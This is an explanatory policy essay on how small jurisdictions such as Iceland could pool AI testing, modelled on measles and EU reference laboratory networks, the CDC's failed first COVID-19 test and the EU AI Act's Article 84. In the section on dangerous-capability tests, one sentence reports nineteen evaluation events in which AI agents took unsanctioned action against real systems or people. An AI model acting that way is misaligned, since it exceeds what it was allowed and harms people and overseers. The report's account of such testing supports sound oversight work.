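# Shared public testing of AI for small jurisdictions, on the model of reference laboratory networks

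## What small jurisdictions need to know about AI systems, and what reference laboratories do

In shared public testing of AI, several governments pool the staff, equipment and test materials needed to test AI systems, and split the cost. This matters most to small jurisdictions, meaning states, provinces, territories and cities that cannot sustain a full testing body of their own, although their schools and hospitals use much the same AI products as everyone else's. The tests, known as AI evaluations, measure what a model or system does, such as how accurate it is or how often it gives unsafe answers. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, eleven jurisdictions now have safety institutes or similar bodies that test the large general models behind many current products. Most governments have no such body. Public health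 agencies dealt with a similar shortage of local expertise by setting up networks in which ordinary laboratories handle routine samples and send difficult ones to a reference laboratory.

In the autumn of 2026, Iceland, which has about 400,000 inhabitants and a language that few people speak elsewhere, faced a typical decision about whether to use AI to make teaching materials. On 8 September the education minister, Inga Sæland, presented the country's latest results in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which indicated that only 56% of pupils had basic reading comprehension. Steingrímsson (2026), in *Að PISA upp í vindinn*, cited that figure in an article on whether AI can translate teaching materials for children. The minister thought it could, and spoke as though it cost nothing, as Kristmannsson (2026) complained in *Gervigreindin alls staðar*. By 17 October she had still not decided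 how to spend the nearly 700 million krónur for new materials, but Jónsson (2026), in *Komi til greina að nýta gervigreind í námsgagnagerð*, reported that she was open to using AI to make them. Iceland will probably face more such decisions, since Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026) describes a government-appointed group's plans for AI across schools and public services.

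Before spending the money, the ministry would want to know how many errors the system makes in a chapter of a science book for twelve-year-olds, and how many of them would mislead a pupil. It would also want to know how long an editor needs to correct the chapter, and whether translation is then still cheaper than writing a new one. The supplier can produce figures, but it has a product to sell. A foreign testing institute may have the methods and the computers but nobody who reads Icelandic. Teachers and linguists in Iceland can judge the text, but designing a test takes different skills.

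Iceland has already gathered evidence about teachers' experience with AI systems. The Directorate of Education and School Services' *AI Pilot Project*, in partnership with Anthropic and Google, offered teachers the two companies' systems for planning lessons. *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, from ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, reports that around 300 teachers were given Google's Gemini and 260 Anthropic's Claude for six months from October 2025. They could use the tools as much or as little as they liked, and only had to fill in a short survey every few weeks. The Icelandic Teachers' Union's *Preparing Teachers for the Age of AI* lists the early outcomes as greater confidence, more collaboration between schools and a better grasp of ethical problems. A ministry can use these findings to plan training, but they don't cover accuracy, and a survey of volunteers cannot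 provide an error rate.

### Four kinds of assessment

The textbook question is whether a product is fit for local use. A government may have three other questions about the same product, and answering one does not answer the others. A translation tool can write excellent Icelandic and still break data-protection law by sending pupils' names abroad. Its underlying model may be able to help people write malware. A tool that passed every test in August can perform worse by November, after an update that nobody in Reykjavík knew about.

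| Assessment | Staff | Computing power | Test data | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a product for local use | Native speakers, people from the trade concerned, someone who can design a sample | Usually little | Real local tasks with verified answers | An ordinary account, with a record of the version |
| Compliance of a product with law | Lawyers and inspectors, with engineers who can turn a legal duty into a measurement | Little to moderate | Cases built around the duty, such as matched essays by pupils from different groups | The supplier's documents and logs, and the power to demand them |
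| Dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models | Specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning | Large, in isolated facilities | Secret tasks, because public ones can end up in training data | The model before release and without its safeguards, sometimes its internal workings |
| Monitoring after deployment | A small standing team, and users who report faults | Little at any one time, but for years | Fresh samples from real use, and a fixed set for comparison | Continuing access, logs and notice of changes |

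Computing power is rarely the obstacle to testing a system's fitness. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. One group, Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed about 20 hours of high-end processor time for a speech-recognition study, and a study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

Good test data in a small language is much harder to find. The usual short cut is to machine-translate an English benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked the quality of Icelandic test sets. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, took samples from twelve test sets and marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. In the machine translation of HellaSwag,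 in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a text, none of the three found a single valid item among 250. About 20% of the items were valid in one translation of ARC, a set of American school science questions, and about 55% in another. WinoGrande, which human translators had adapted for Iceland, had no severely flawed items in the sample.

The errors include a "question" that consists of the Icelandic word for gases repeated 399 times, and Louis Pasteur's name rendered as Louis Guðmundsson. Test sets described as human-translated can also contain errors. The Belebele paper reports that only fluent experts worked on the reading test, yet the Icelandic version translates "Turkey" as the bird in an item where the country is the right answer. The study has weaknesses: the annotators knew that some sets were machine-made, they agreed poorly on three of the twelve, and they did not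 measure how far the flaws alter the ranking of models. A bad test set may still separate strong models from weak ones, but a ministry cannot use it to estimate how many mistakes to expect in a textbook.

Compliance can be tested only against a definite rule, and few such rules exist. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reviewed the provisions of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Existing duties fall mostly on those who buy, deploy or distribute the systems. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates older than general-purpose AI, so in practice the job goes to a regulator that already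 has other work, perhaps a data-protection office or a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products already on sale comply with the law. Where the law sets no requirement, a ministry can write its own into the purchase contract and test against that.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are the hardest for a small government to run. Testers may give a model software tools and let it attempt an intrusion in a closed-off network, and keeping that network closed takes skill. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 count by the UK AI Security Institute of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Testers also depend largely on companies' goodwill for access to models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with five companies, according to the OECD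 post.

A small state has little reason to repeat this work, since the model sold in Reykjavík is generally the same one sold in London, but it does have reason to add tests in its own language. Adan and colleagues point to research in which models produced more harmful content in languages with few digital resources, so a safeguard that works in English needs a separate check in Icelandic.

Monitoring takes less expertise but more patience. Údarás na Gaeltachta, the public agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, runs a leaderboard of models' performance in Irish with two universities and independent researchers. The agency's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that in the first month four new models entered the top five and GPT-5 dropped from second place to sixth. Gemini 3 Flash stayed first, ahead of the larger Gemini 3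 Pro, so a buyer who assumed the larger model was better at Irish would have chosen wrongly on these tests.

According to the OECD, Iceland already monitors its public digital services after launch through audit logs and anonymous usage statistics. These records show that a service is running and how people use it. Somebody still has to read a sample of the output to find errors in the Icelandic, and must keep doing so after the project funding ends. All twelve of the African projects depended on temporary funding or access.

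### Reference, referral and calibration laboratories

Laboratory medicine has separate names for several of the roles a pool would need to fill. *Reference, calibration and referral laboratories* (Buchta, Benka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these roles for Europe, where new EU rules had made the differences urgent.

A reference laboratory is formally responsible for confirming difficult results, setting methods and supporting the other laboratories in a network. An authority such as the European Commission, a government or the World Health Organization designates it for this role. A national reference laboratory serves one country, usually for a particular group of diseases. For instance, when a hospital laboratory finds what looks like diphtheria, it forwards the specimen to the national reference laboratory, which confirms the finding, determines the type and reports it for surveillance.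 The national laboratory may also keep reference strains that others can use to check their methods, and it advises the health authorities. The work of EU reference laboratories for diagnostic products is closer to testing AI products. For the highest-risk kits, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV, they verify the manufacturer's performance claims before the kit receives its certificate.

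A referral laboratory is any outside laboratory to which another one submits a sample or data for examination. It may have rare expertise or just be staffed at night. A calibration laboratory serves patients indirectly. Its staff use slow, expensive and very accurate methods to determine how much of a substance a material contains, and manufacturers and the organisers of quality checks then use that material as a standard. Buchta and colleagues counted only 27 calibration laboratories on the international register, in six countries.

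People often confuse these names. Of 187 articles from the first seven months of 2024, 72 (39%) used "reference laboratory" for what was plainly a referral laboratory. The distinction matters because the sender's responsibility differs. A hospital laboratory that chooses a referral laboratory must review its competence and is responsible to the patient or physician for the result. When the rules require a laboratory to send a specimen to the national reference laboratory for surveillance, the sender has no choice of laboratory and cannot take on that responsibility. A ministry that hires a consultancy to test a chatbot has made a referral, whatever the consultancy calls itself, and should check for itself whether the consultancy is competent. Nobody was doing the calibration laboratory's job for the Icelandic test sets. A few researchers found the flaws because they kept noticing oddities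 during a simple review.

Proficiency testing checks whether laboratories get the right answers. An organiser sends the same items to every participant without revealing what they contain. The participants examine them as they would any other sample, and the organiser compares each result with an assigned value, which is treated as correct. The organiser may know that value in advance, because a calibration laboratory has measured the material, or may derive it from the participants' own results. A laboratory that reports a positive specimen as negative has made an error, even if its paperwork is in order. For AI, the equivalent would be for several testing bodies to evaluate the same system and have their findings checked for correctness.

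Accreditation is a formal finding by an independent body that a laboratory is competent to carry out named tests. The body's assessors visit the laboratory and check its staff training, equipment maintenance, evidence that its methods work, and the records needed to reconstruct a result. They judge against a published standard, ISO 15189 for medical laboratories and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation covers only the tests it lists, so accreditation to test for measles antibodies doesn't show that a laboratory can sequence the measles virus. Designation is separate, and a government can grant it whether or not a laboratory is accredited.

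A network needs both accreditation and proficiency testing because each catches faults that the other misses. A laboratory can pass its assessment visit and then produce wrong results a month later because of a bad batch of reagent, which the next round of proficiency testing would expose. A good proficiency score covers only a handful of items, on which the staff may have taken unusual care, and does not show whether the laboratory could trace a mistake or cope with losing its only expert. To join the register of calibration laboratories, a laboratory must therefore be accredited and take part in international comparisons.

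### What makes an assessment credible

A small government has good reason to believe an assessment if the test measures what matters locally, the tester is competent and independent of the interested parties, and the result can be repeated.

Local relevance comes first because the requirements that follow can't make up for its absence. A competent and independent institute could run the Icelandic HellaSwag a hundred times, get the same score each time and learn nothing useful to a school. Accreditation and proficiency testing are meant to establish competence. For AI, competence requires knowledge of the language and setting as well as knowledge of how to test a model, and one institution seldom has both.

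Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work free of undue influence from the developers and from whoever supplies the computers, money or access it depends on. A ministry that has already announced the savings it expects from a system is also an interested party. The two suppliers were partners in Iceland's pilot. That is reasonable for a trial of how teachers respond to a tool, but it would be a serious weakness in a test of the tool's accuracy.

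To repeat a result, a second team needs the same questions, instructions to the model, scoring rules and version of the system. It also needs the means to run the test, which even a team that helped design it may not have. Kenya's institute built tasks and tools and annotated data for an international exercise in 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running the models, so it is unclear whether the institute could have repeated the work alone. Many AI systems also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so testers have to ask many times and report a range.

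AI systems differ most from blood samples in how hard it is to repeat a test. A laboratory can divide a specimen, freeze one half and send the other to a colleague abroad. If their results disagree, they can examine the frozen half, and they don't need permission from the company that made the diagnostic kit. Most commercial AI systems, by contrast, run on computers controlled by their makers or the makers' partners. The maker can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safeguards overnight. It can also withdraw the old version, after which nobody outside can check an earlier finding. The maker also decides who may test the system, how much and on what terms.

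Models with downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, are more like a frozen specimen, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and send an identical one to another tester. One of them, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was among the five best models for Irish in June 2026.

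## How laboratory networks divide the work between local and central laboratories

A laboratory can divide a blood sample and send half of it abroad, so health authorities can choose where each part of the testing takes place. The largest network that works this way is the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network, which the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. In 2015 it had 703 laboratories (506 subnational, 180 national, 14 regional reference and three global specialised), according to *Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network Support for Elimination Goals, 2010–2015*. They were in 165 countries but served 191, so 26 countries relied entirely on laboratories abroad. The network has since grown to 762 laboratories, which carried out more than 600,000 antibody tests in 2023.

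### A sample's route through the measles network

Suppose a clinic in the Gambia sees a child with a fever and a rash. Measles and rubella can look alike, so a nurse takes blood and a throat swab and sends both to the national laboratory. Staff there use a commercial kit to test the blood for measles IgM, a type of antibody that appears soon after infection. If they find it, they report a measles case to the managers of the national immunisation programme. If they don't, they test the same blood for rubella. The network's target is for laboratories to report at least 80% of results within four days of receiving the sample.

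The swab is used to identify the strain of the virus. If the national laboratory has no equipment for genetic tests, it forwards the swab to a regional reference laboratory. In West Africa, 16 of 17 countries have a national laboratory, but the whole subregion shares one regional reference laboratory, in Côte d'Ivoire, according to *The African measles and rubella laboratory network*. Staff at such a laboratory can read a stretch of 450 letters of the virus's genetic code and compare it with sequences from other countries. The comparison helps epidemiologists work out whether the child caught a virus already circulating in the Gambia or one that a traveller brought in. The genetic test also matters if the child was vaccinated against measles shortly before falling ill, because the IgM test cannot distinguish a reaction to the vaccine from a real infection.

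National laboratories send some blood samples to reference laboratories too. If an IgM result looks doubtful, a reference laboratory can measure how tightly IgG, another type of antibody, binds to the virus. Weak binding suggests a recent infection or vaccination, and strong binding suggests an older one. National laboratories also send at least 50 samples a year, or 10% of those they have tested, for a second test. Most of these are ordinary samples whose results raised no doubts. If a national laboratory sent only the results its staff found puzzling, a fault in its routine work could go unnoticed for years. For full recognition by WHO, the two laboratories' results must match for at least 90% of the samples.

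A few samples go on to global specialised laboratories, such as those in the United States, Britain and Japan, but these mainly serve other laboratories. Mulders sets out the duties of each tier in *Objectives and organization of the global laboratory network*, a chapter of the network's manual.

| Tier | Work on samples | Duties to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Subnational | Antibody tests; packing of samples for genetic work elsewhere | Sends a share of its samples to the national laboratory for retesting |
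| National | Antibody tests; genetic tests where it has the equipment | Monitors subnational laboratories; forwards what it cannot test; sends a share of its samples up for retesting |
| Regional reference | Samples from other countries that need special methods; identification of strains | Confirms national results, trains national staff, coordinates proficiency testing and helps to develop methods |
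| Global specialised | A few difficult samples | Develops methods, evaluates kits, prepares standards and test panels, trains regional staff and maintains the genetic databases |

The local laboratories could not do their share without the upper tiers. The Gambian technician works from a common manual, with a kit whose quality the network monitors, and may have learned the method at a network workshop. Many laboratories also receive kits and reagents through the International Reagent Resource, a supply service that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up. In return, the upper tiers receive samples and sequences from nearly every country, which they need to track the virus across borders.

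Most of this division depends on how often a laboratory would use a test and how much skill the test takes. Every national laboratory regularly needs the IgM test, and the kit makes it fairly simple to run. Only a few specialised laboratories can run the most sensitive measurement of immunity, which requires live virus and a lot of practice. A small laboratory that attempted it twice a year would probably do it badly.

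The division of work also changes over time. While measles is common, laboratories only need to test enough patients to confirm each outbreak. Once a country approaches elimination, they have to test every suspected case and trace where the virus came from, so much more of the work needs genetic methods. Many national laboratories acquired the machines for these methods during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they now do some of the work they used to send away.

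### Reference laboratories in the EU and the United States

The EU has a similar hierarchy for food safety, animal health and plant health, but there the law requires it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the European Commission chooses EU reference laboratories through a public selection process. Each must be accredited, free from conflicts of interest and equipped to work in an emergency, and the Commission can withdraw the designation of any that falls short. The EU laboratories supply national reference laboratories with methods and reference materials, train their staff, organise comparisons between the laboratories and help diagnose outbreaks. The national laboratories coordinate the official laboratories that do the routine testing.

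The European Union's *Official Controls Regulation* (2017) requires every member state to designate at least one national reference laboratory for each EU reference laboratory. Building them all would be a heavy burden for Malta or Luxembourg, so Article 100(1) lets a state designate a laboratory in another member state or in a non-EU country that belongs to the European Economic Area, such as Norway or Iceland. The same laboratory can serve several states. It must meet the same requirements for staff, equipment and impartiality as a domestic one, and the state that designates it must publish its name and address. This paragraph follows the 2017 wording of the regulation, which is still in force with later amendments.

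Article 100 is the most useful legal model for a pool of small jurisdictions because it makes each state responsible for having a competent laboratory without requiring it to own one. However, it doesn't settle what the host may charge, or whose samples come first if both countries have an outbreak in the same week. A small state would need to agree on these points with the host beforehand.

A legal framework also cannot guarantee that enough good laboratories will apply. For the highest-risk diagnostic kits, which come under a separate EU law, the European Commission invited laboratories to apply in eight categories. It designated five laboratories to cover four of them. In the other four, either no applicant met the criteria or the suitable applicants could not handle the expected volume of work, so the Commission issued a second call.

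The US Laboratory Response Network relies much more on a single institution, the CDC. It consists of about 130 government laboratories, and its biological branch introduces new tests for infectious diseases in state and local laboratories. According to *Using the Best Laboratory Science to Advance Public Health* (2023), a draft by the outside advisers on the CDC's Advisory Committee to the Director, the network includes no commercial laboratories or advanced hospital laboratories, so its technology improves only when the CDC has the money, expertise and will to improve it.

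During the 2022 mpox outbreak, member laboratories used a test that the CDC had developed twenty years earlier, when officials feared a smallpox attack. It could detect the mpox virus, but nobody had adapted it to current sampling devices or automated machines, so the laboratories could process only a few samples. The CDC then brought in five commercial laboratories, which adapted the test for large volumes. The advisers had also heard of long delays in results for rare pathogens, even though other laboratories could run the same tests.

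### What very small members keep and what they send away

Some very small countries do their own basic testing. Iceland, Malta, Seychelles and the Maldives each have a national laboratory in the measles network. They can do this because the IgM test needs only a commercial kit and modest equipment. Luxembourg has one of Europe's three regional reference laboratories, and the other two are in Germany and Russia. A small state can therefore specialise in one subject and serve much larger neighbours, while sending them its samples in other subjects.

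In the Caribbean, countries such as Cuba and Haiti have national laboratories, but Barbados, Grenada and the other small English-speaking islands do not. The laboratory of the Caribbean Public Health Agency, in Trinidad and Tobago, acts as their shared reference laboratory. It forms an extra tier between the islands and the regional laboratories in Brazil, Canada and the United States. In the Pacific, Fiji, French Polynesia, Guam, New Caledonia and Papua New Guinea have national laboratories for measles. Samoa, Tonga, Kiribati and Tuvalu have none in the network, and the nearest regional reference laboratory is in Australia.

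Some of the work has to happen locally, even where there is no laboratory. A clinician must suspect measles, take the right sample, record the patient's vaccinations and get the sample to the airport in good condition. When the result comes back, a health official has to decide whether to vaccinate a school or trace the passengers on a flight.

Transporting a sample may take longer than testing it. The network's four-day target starts when the laboratory receives the sample, so a laboratory in Trinidad could meet it even if the sample had waited a week on another island for a flight. The useful figure for a health ministry is the total time from clinic to result, including weekends and customs.

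WHO's *National Laboratory System*, a set of benchmarks for countries, lists what a country should have if it wants to send samples abroad for testing: agreements with its neighbours on carrying dangerous specimens across the border, material transfer agreements (contracts on what the recipient may do with a sample), a courier that accepts infectious material, and staff certified in packing it. WHO puts these arrangements near the bottom of its five-level scale. Countries at the lowest level have no transport system or improvise one for each sample.

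On a small island, a gap in any of these can stop a shipment. The only person with a packing certificate may be on leave, or the foreign laboratory may refuse the sample until lawyers have signed the transfer agreement. WHO also recommends monitoring the condition of specimens on arrival, since a sample left in a hot warehouse for two days may give a misleading result. At the highest level of the scale, a country has a pool of trained shippers always available and practises international shipments before it needs them.

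Sending an AI system away for testing takes preparation, just as shipping a laboratory sample does. To test a tutoring program, for example, a foreign tester needs an account, the supplier's permission and perhaps real pupils' essays, which data-protection law may prevent a school from sending abroad. If the education ministry starts arranging these only after parents complain, the school year may end before the test begins.

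### The failure of the first US COVID-19 test

In early 2020 the United States depended on one central laboratory for its first COVID-19 test, and the test failed. The CDC usually develops the first American test for a new disease, because it is often the first to obtain samples, and then distributes it to state and local public health laboratories. For COVID-19, a research laboratory specialising in respiratory viruses did this work with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. In *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), auditors from the health department's Office of Inspector General reported that the laboratory had no written procedures for making test kits. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

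The kit used PCR, which copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark the stretch, and another piece, the probe, gives off light as the copies build up. The CDC's kit targeted three stretches, N1, N2 and N3. N1 and N2 were specific to the new virus. The CDC included N3, which would also detect related coronaviruses, in case mutations made the other two useless. With each batch of samples, a laboratory also tests plain water, which should give no signal.

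The scientists had no patient samples, so they needed synthetic material that resembled the virus to check the kit. Outside manufacturers could not supply it for at least two weeks, so the lead laboratory pressed the CDC's Core Laboratory, which was already making the primers and probes, to make it too. Core staff normally kept the two jobs apart because a trace of the synthetic material in the kits would produce a signal even in plain water. They agreed and took extra precautions.

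The material got into the kits. The CDC's own investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus...* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), examined a water sample that had tested positive for N1. About a third of the genetic fragments matched the virus except at four letters, and a synthetic template that the CDC had made at about that time had the same four differences. It concluded that the contamination happened while the bulk ingredients were in a research laboratory for quality checks. The former head of the lead laboratory has blamed the Core Laboratory instead.

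N3 had a different fault. Its probe and one of its primers could stick together and give a signal with no virus present. Lee and colleagues found the same unwanted products in reagents from an outside supplier. This is good evidence of a design fault, since those reagents had never been through the CDC's production process. But N3 gave false signals in 97% of water samples with the kits sent to the states, and in only 0.5 to 2% with the supplier's reagents. Older reagents failed more often, but Lee and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

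In February 2020 an official from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, visited the CDC and concluded that N3's design was sound and that contamination had caused the trouble. An outside panel later studied the evidence for the CDC Advisory Committee to the Director's *Review of the Shortcomings of CDC's First COVID-19 Test* (2023). It found the design fault to be the more convincing explanation and noted that commonly used software could have predicted it.

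Internal checks should have stopped the kits from leaving, but nobody had set a pass mark in advance. Staff also used the wrong procedure in the first round of quality control. When they used the right one, one kit in three failed, but the CDC neither recalled the kits nor warned the recipients. According to the CDC Advisory Committee to the Director, this failure came before the kits went out, but the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that the CDC shipped them before finishing the checks and noticed the discrepancy afterwards.

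The way the work was organised made such mistakes more likely. Three laboratories in two CDC centres took part, and no one person was in charge of all three. They kept their documents in two incompatible systems, and about four versions of the quality-control procedure were in circulation. CDC officials described their improvised approach to quality to the outside panel as a "Franken-QMS hybrid" (QMS stands for quality management system). The FDA could not have found the contamination in its review, because the CDC's application contained results from an earlier, clean batch.

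The CDC began sending out the kits on 5 or 6 February. Each public health laboratory had to verify its kit before using it on patients. Several saw signals in plain water within two days, so they caught the fault before it could produce false results for patients. According to the CDC Advisory Committee to the Director, the CDC at first apparently suggested that the local laboratories' quality systems were to blame.

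State laboratories and hospitals had no other authorised test. After the government's emergency declaration of 4 February, they could apply to the FDA for authorisation of their own tests, but many didn't know this. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) found that most developers also had trouble getting virus samples to prove their tests worked. The FDA dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories using the tests, so it assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing. On 21 February it learned that only seven were, and the CDC assured it that those seven, with the CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta, could meet the country's needs.

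On 24 February, the association of public health laboratories asked the head of the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. Two days later the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out N3. On 29 February it authorised a second test, from New York State, and let qualified laboratories start testing before applying for authorisation. By 3 March, almost four weeks after the first kits went out, 46 public health laboratories could use the corrected CDC test. According to the CDC Advisory Committee to the Director, the delay contributed to the early failures of the pandemic response, above all in New York City.

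In the CDC's defence, it had a working test within two months of the first reports of the outbreak, and it published information that others could use to make their own tests. Opening the market also caused problems. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale under relaxed rules, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found that some of the tests that skipped review performed poorly. Local laboratories lacked tests they could trust both when only one test was authorised and when the market was open without review.

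A central laboratory is often the right place to develop a difficult method, and no state laboratory could have done all of the CDC's work. The weakness was that there was no second source when the first one failed. The outside panel recommended that the CDC share test development with several public, academic and commercial laboratories. The CDC already planned to have two public health laboratories make the same test. Having two makers would help if one contaminated its batch, but both would reproduce a fault in the design. The panel therefore also wanted different versions of a test.

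A pool for testing AI has the same weakness if all its members rely on one institute. An error in that institute's scoring program would affect every member. A second institute that ran the same program on the same questions would repeat the error and seem to confirm the result. A pool therefore needs a second institute that can build its own test for the most important findings, and members that check what they receive.

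### Skills to keep at home, and a division of work for AI

A jurisdiction can outsource most of the technical work, but someone at home has to turn a decision into a question that a test can answer. An Icelandic official who asks a foreign institute whether a model is good at Icelandic will get a score, probably from a general benchmark. If the official asks about misleading errors in translated textbooks, the institute will need real chapters, a definition of a misleading error and teachers to mark the results, all from Iceland. The official should also decide in advance how many errors would be too many, because it is tempting to adjust the limit once the results are in. The CDC, for example, had no limit for failed kits when a third of its kits failed.

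Interpreting the result takes some statistics. Suppose the teachers find misleading errors in 6 of 200 randomly chosen passages. The error rate in the sample is 3%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A ministry that would accept 2% but not 5% can't decide on this evidence and should pay for a larger sample. The reader of the report also has to check that the institute tested the version on sale, with the settings the schools will use.

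The most valuable practice to copy from the American state laboratories is verification on arrival. Before a system goes into use, local staff can give it a few dozen tasks to which they know the answers and compare the results with the tester's report. A check this small cannot measure an error rate precisely, but it can reveal that the school version runs on a weaker model or that somebody has set it up incorrectly. Whoever does the check needs the authority to delay the launch and a direct contact at the institute who takes complaints seriously.

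For a very small government, this may mean one or two permanent posts, with teachers, nurses or lawyers joining for particular tests. The regional tier will be harder to find, because national AI institutes work for their own governments. None appears to have taken on a duty to small neighbours like that of the measles network's regional laboratories, which have a standing duty to test what other countries send them. In the table below, "regional" means a centre that several jurisdictions share because they have a language, laws or suppliers in common.

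| Assessment | Main place of the work | Reason | Work at other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a product for local use | Local | Only local people can choose realistic tasks and judge the answers, and the computing cost is usually low | A regional centre supplies the test design, software and statistical advice |
| Compliance of a product with law | Regional, where jurisdictions share the law | Engineers can turn a legal duty into a measurement once and use it in several countries | Local authorities choose the cases, demand documents and decide on penalties; where the law is purely local, they also lead the testing |
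| Dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models | Central, in at least two institutes | The work needs rare specialists, secret tasks, secure facilities and early access, and the models are largely the same everywhere | Local or regional speakers check whether safeguards also work in their languages |
| Monitoring after deployment | Local for samples and complaints, regional for repeated tests | Users notice faults in daily work, while one centre can rerun a fixed test after every update and warn all members | Central institutes investigate serious faults that appear in several places |

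## Testing facilities for AI that many users can share

The EU's AI Act provides for something like the regional laboratories of the measles network. Article 84 requires the European Commission to designate at least one body to test AI products for the authorities of any member state. This duty has applied since August 2026, but by early December the Commission did not appear to have designated one. In the United States, a coalition of hospitals and technology companies tried to create a national network of AI testing laboratories without a law to support it, and gave up in 2025.

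### What Article 84 requires

*Article 84* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to carry out the tasks in Article 21(6) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on checking products already on sale. The structures must also give independent technical or scientific advice to the Commission, to market surveillance authorities and to the board on which the member states coordinate their work on the act. Their purpose is to reinforce the member states' own capacities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 152*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the duty took effect.

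EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024), a summary of a related funding call, describes the facilities' tasks. They test products at the request of market surveillance authorities or the Commission, including its AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models. They also give technical advice, develop new ways of analysing AI systems and help make test results reliable. Only public bodies can use them, so a supplier can't commission a favourable test from the laboratory that may later check its product for a regulator.

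Suppose parents in Malta complain that a program that marks school essays is unfair to pupils who speak Maltese at home. The market surveillance authority's two engineers have never tested a language model. The authority could ask the testing structure to run the program on pairs of English essays that differ only in phrases typical of Maltese speakers, and to compare the marks. The structure would report how much the marks differed. The authority would still have to decide whether the difference broke the law and what the supplier must do about it. If Latvia received a similar complaint a year later, the structure could reuse the method with new essays.

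### How the Commission chooses facilities for other products

The 2019 law already gives the EU shared laboratories for ordinary goods, called Union testing facilities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1267* (2022) sets out how the European Commission appoints them. The Commission first consults a network of national market surveillance authorities on which kinds of product need a facility and what conditions a host should meet. It then publishes a call for expressions of interest, and public laboratories in the member states apply. The Commission can also appoint one of its own laboratories directly. After assessing the applications, it adopts a decision that names the laboratory, the product category and a review date. If the laboratory later stops meeting the conditions, the Commission can withdraw the designation.

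The European Commission designated a French facility for toys in 2023 and added one in 2024 for ecodesign, the rules on products' energy use and environmental impact. Under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/526* (2025), Lithuania's communications regulator tests electromagnetic compatibility, meaning whether a device disturbs other electronic equipment or is disturbed by it. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1481* (2026) designated Greece's General Chemical State Laboratory, part of the country's tax authority, for textiles.

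Lithuania has fewer than three million inhabitants, but its laboratory now serves authorities across the EU, much as Luxembourg's measles laboratory serves larger neighbours. Lithuania and Greece each put forward an existing public body, so neither had to found a new institution.

The Lithuanian laboratory is due for its first review in April 2030 and the Greek one in July 2031, with further reviews every five years. That interval may be short enough for textiles but too long for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. The Commission could set a much earlier review date for an AI facility, because the 2022 rules let it choose the time limit in each decision.

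"AI" is also a far broader category than "textiles". A laboratory good at testing face recognition may know nothing about testing AI that handles essays. Article 84 allows for several testing structures, and the Commission could divide the work between them by subject, as it does for goods. At least two should be able to test the same thing by different methods, so that a fault in one method doesn't delay testing, as it did when American laboratories had only the CDC's COVID-19 test.

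Article 84 takes its list of tasks from the 2019 law but does not mention the appointment procedure, so the Commission may be free to choose another. Its 2024 funding call also used the name "Union testing facilities" for AI, which suggests the Commission had the same model in mind.

### Why there is no AI facility yet

That call offered €1.5 million for a 24-month pilot. According to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, the winners were to deliver a tested set of procedures and tools, training material for market surveillance authorities, and recommendations for a permanent facility. They also had to test their approach on some AI systems and contribute to the technical standards that will spell out the act's requirements.

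Ideal-ist estimates that the grant agreement was due by the end of January 2025. A two-year project that began then would finish in early 2027, so the Commission may be waiting for the recommendations. This is a guess based on an estimated timetable, and the delay could have other causes.

The pilot's budget was small compared with what the EU spends on testing for companies, although a pilot costs less than the permanent service it prepares for. The Commission and the member states have put more than €220 million into what the European Commission's *testing and experimentation facilities* page describes as real-world test environments, for example for AI in cities. Companies can use these to improve a product before selling it, but regulators have no shared facility for checking it afterwards.

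### What the 2026 amendments mean for a small authority

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change Article 84, but it changed much of the work that a testing structure would do.

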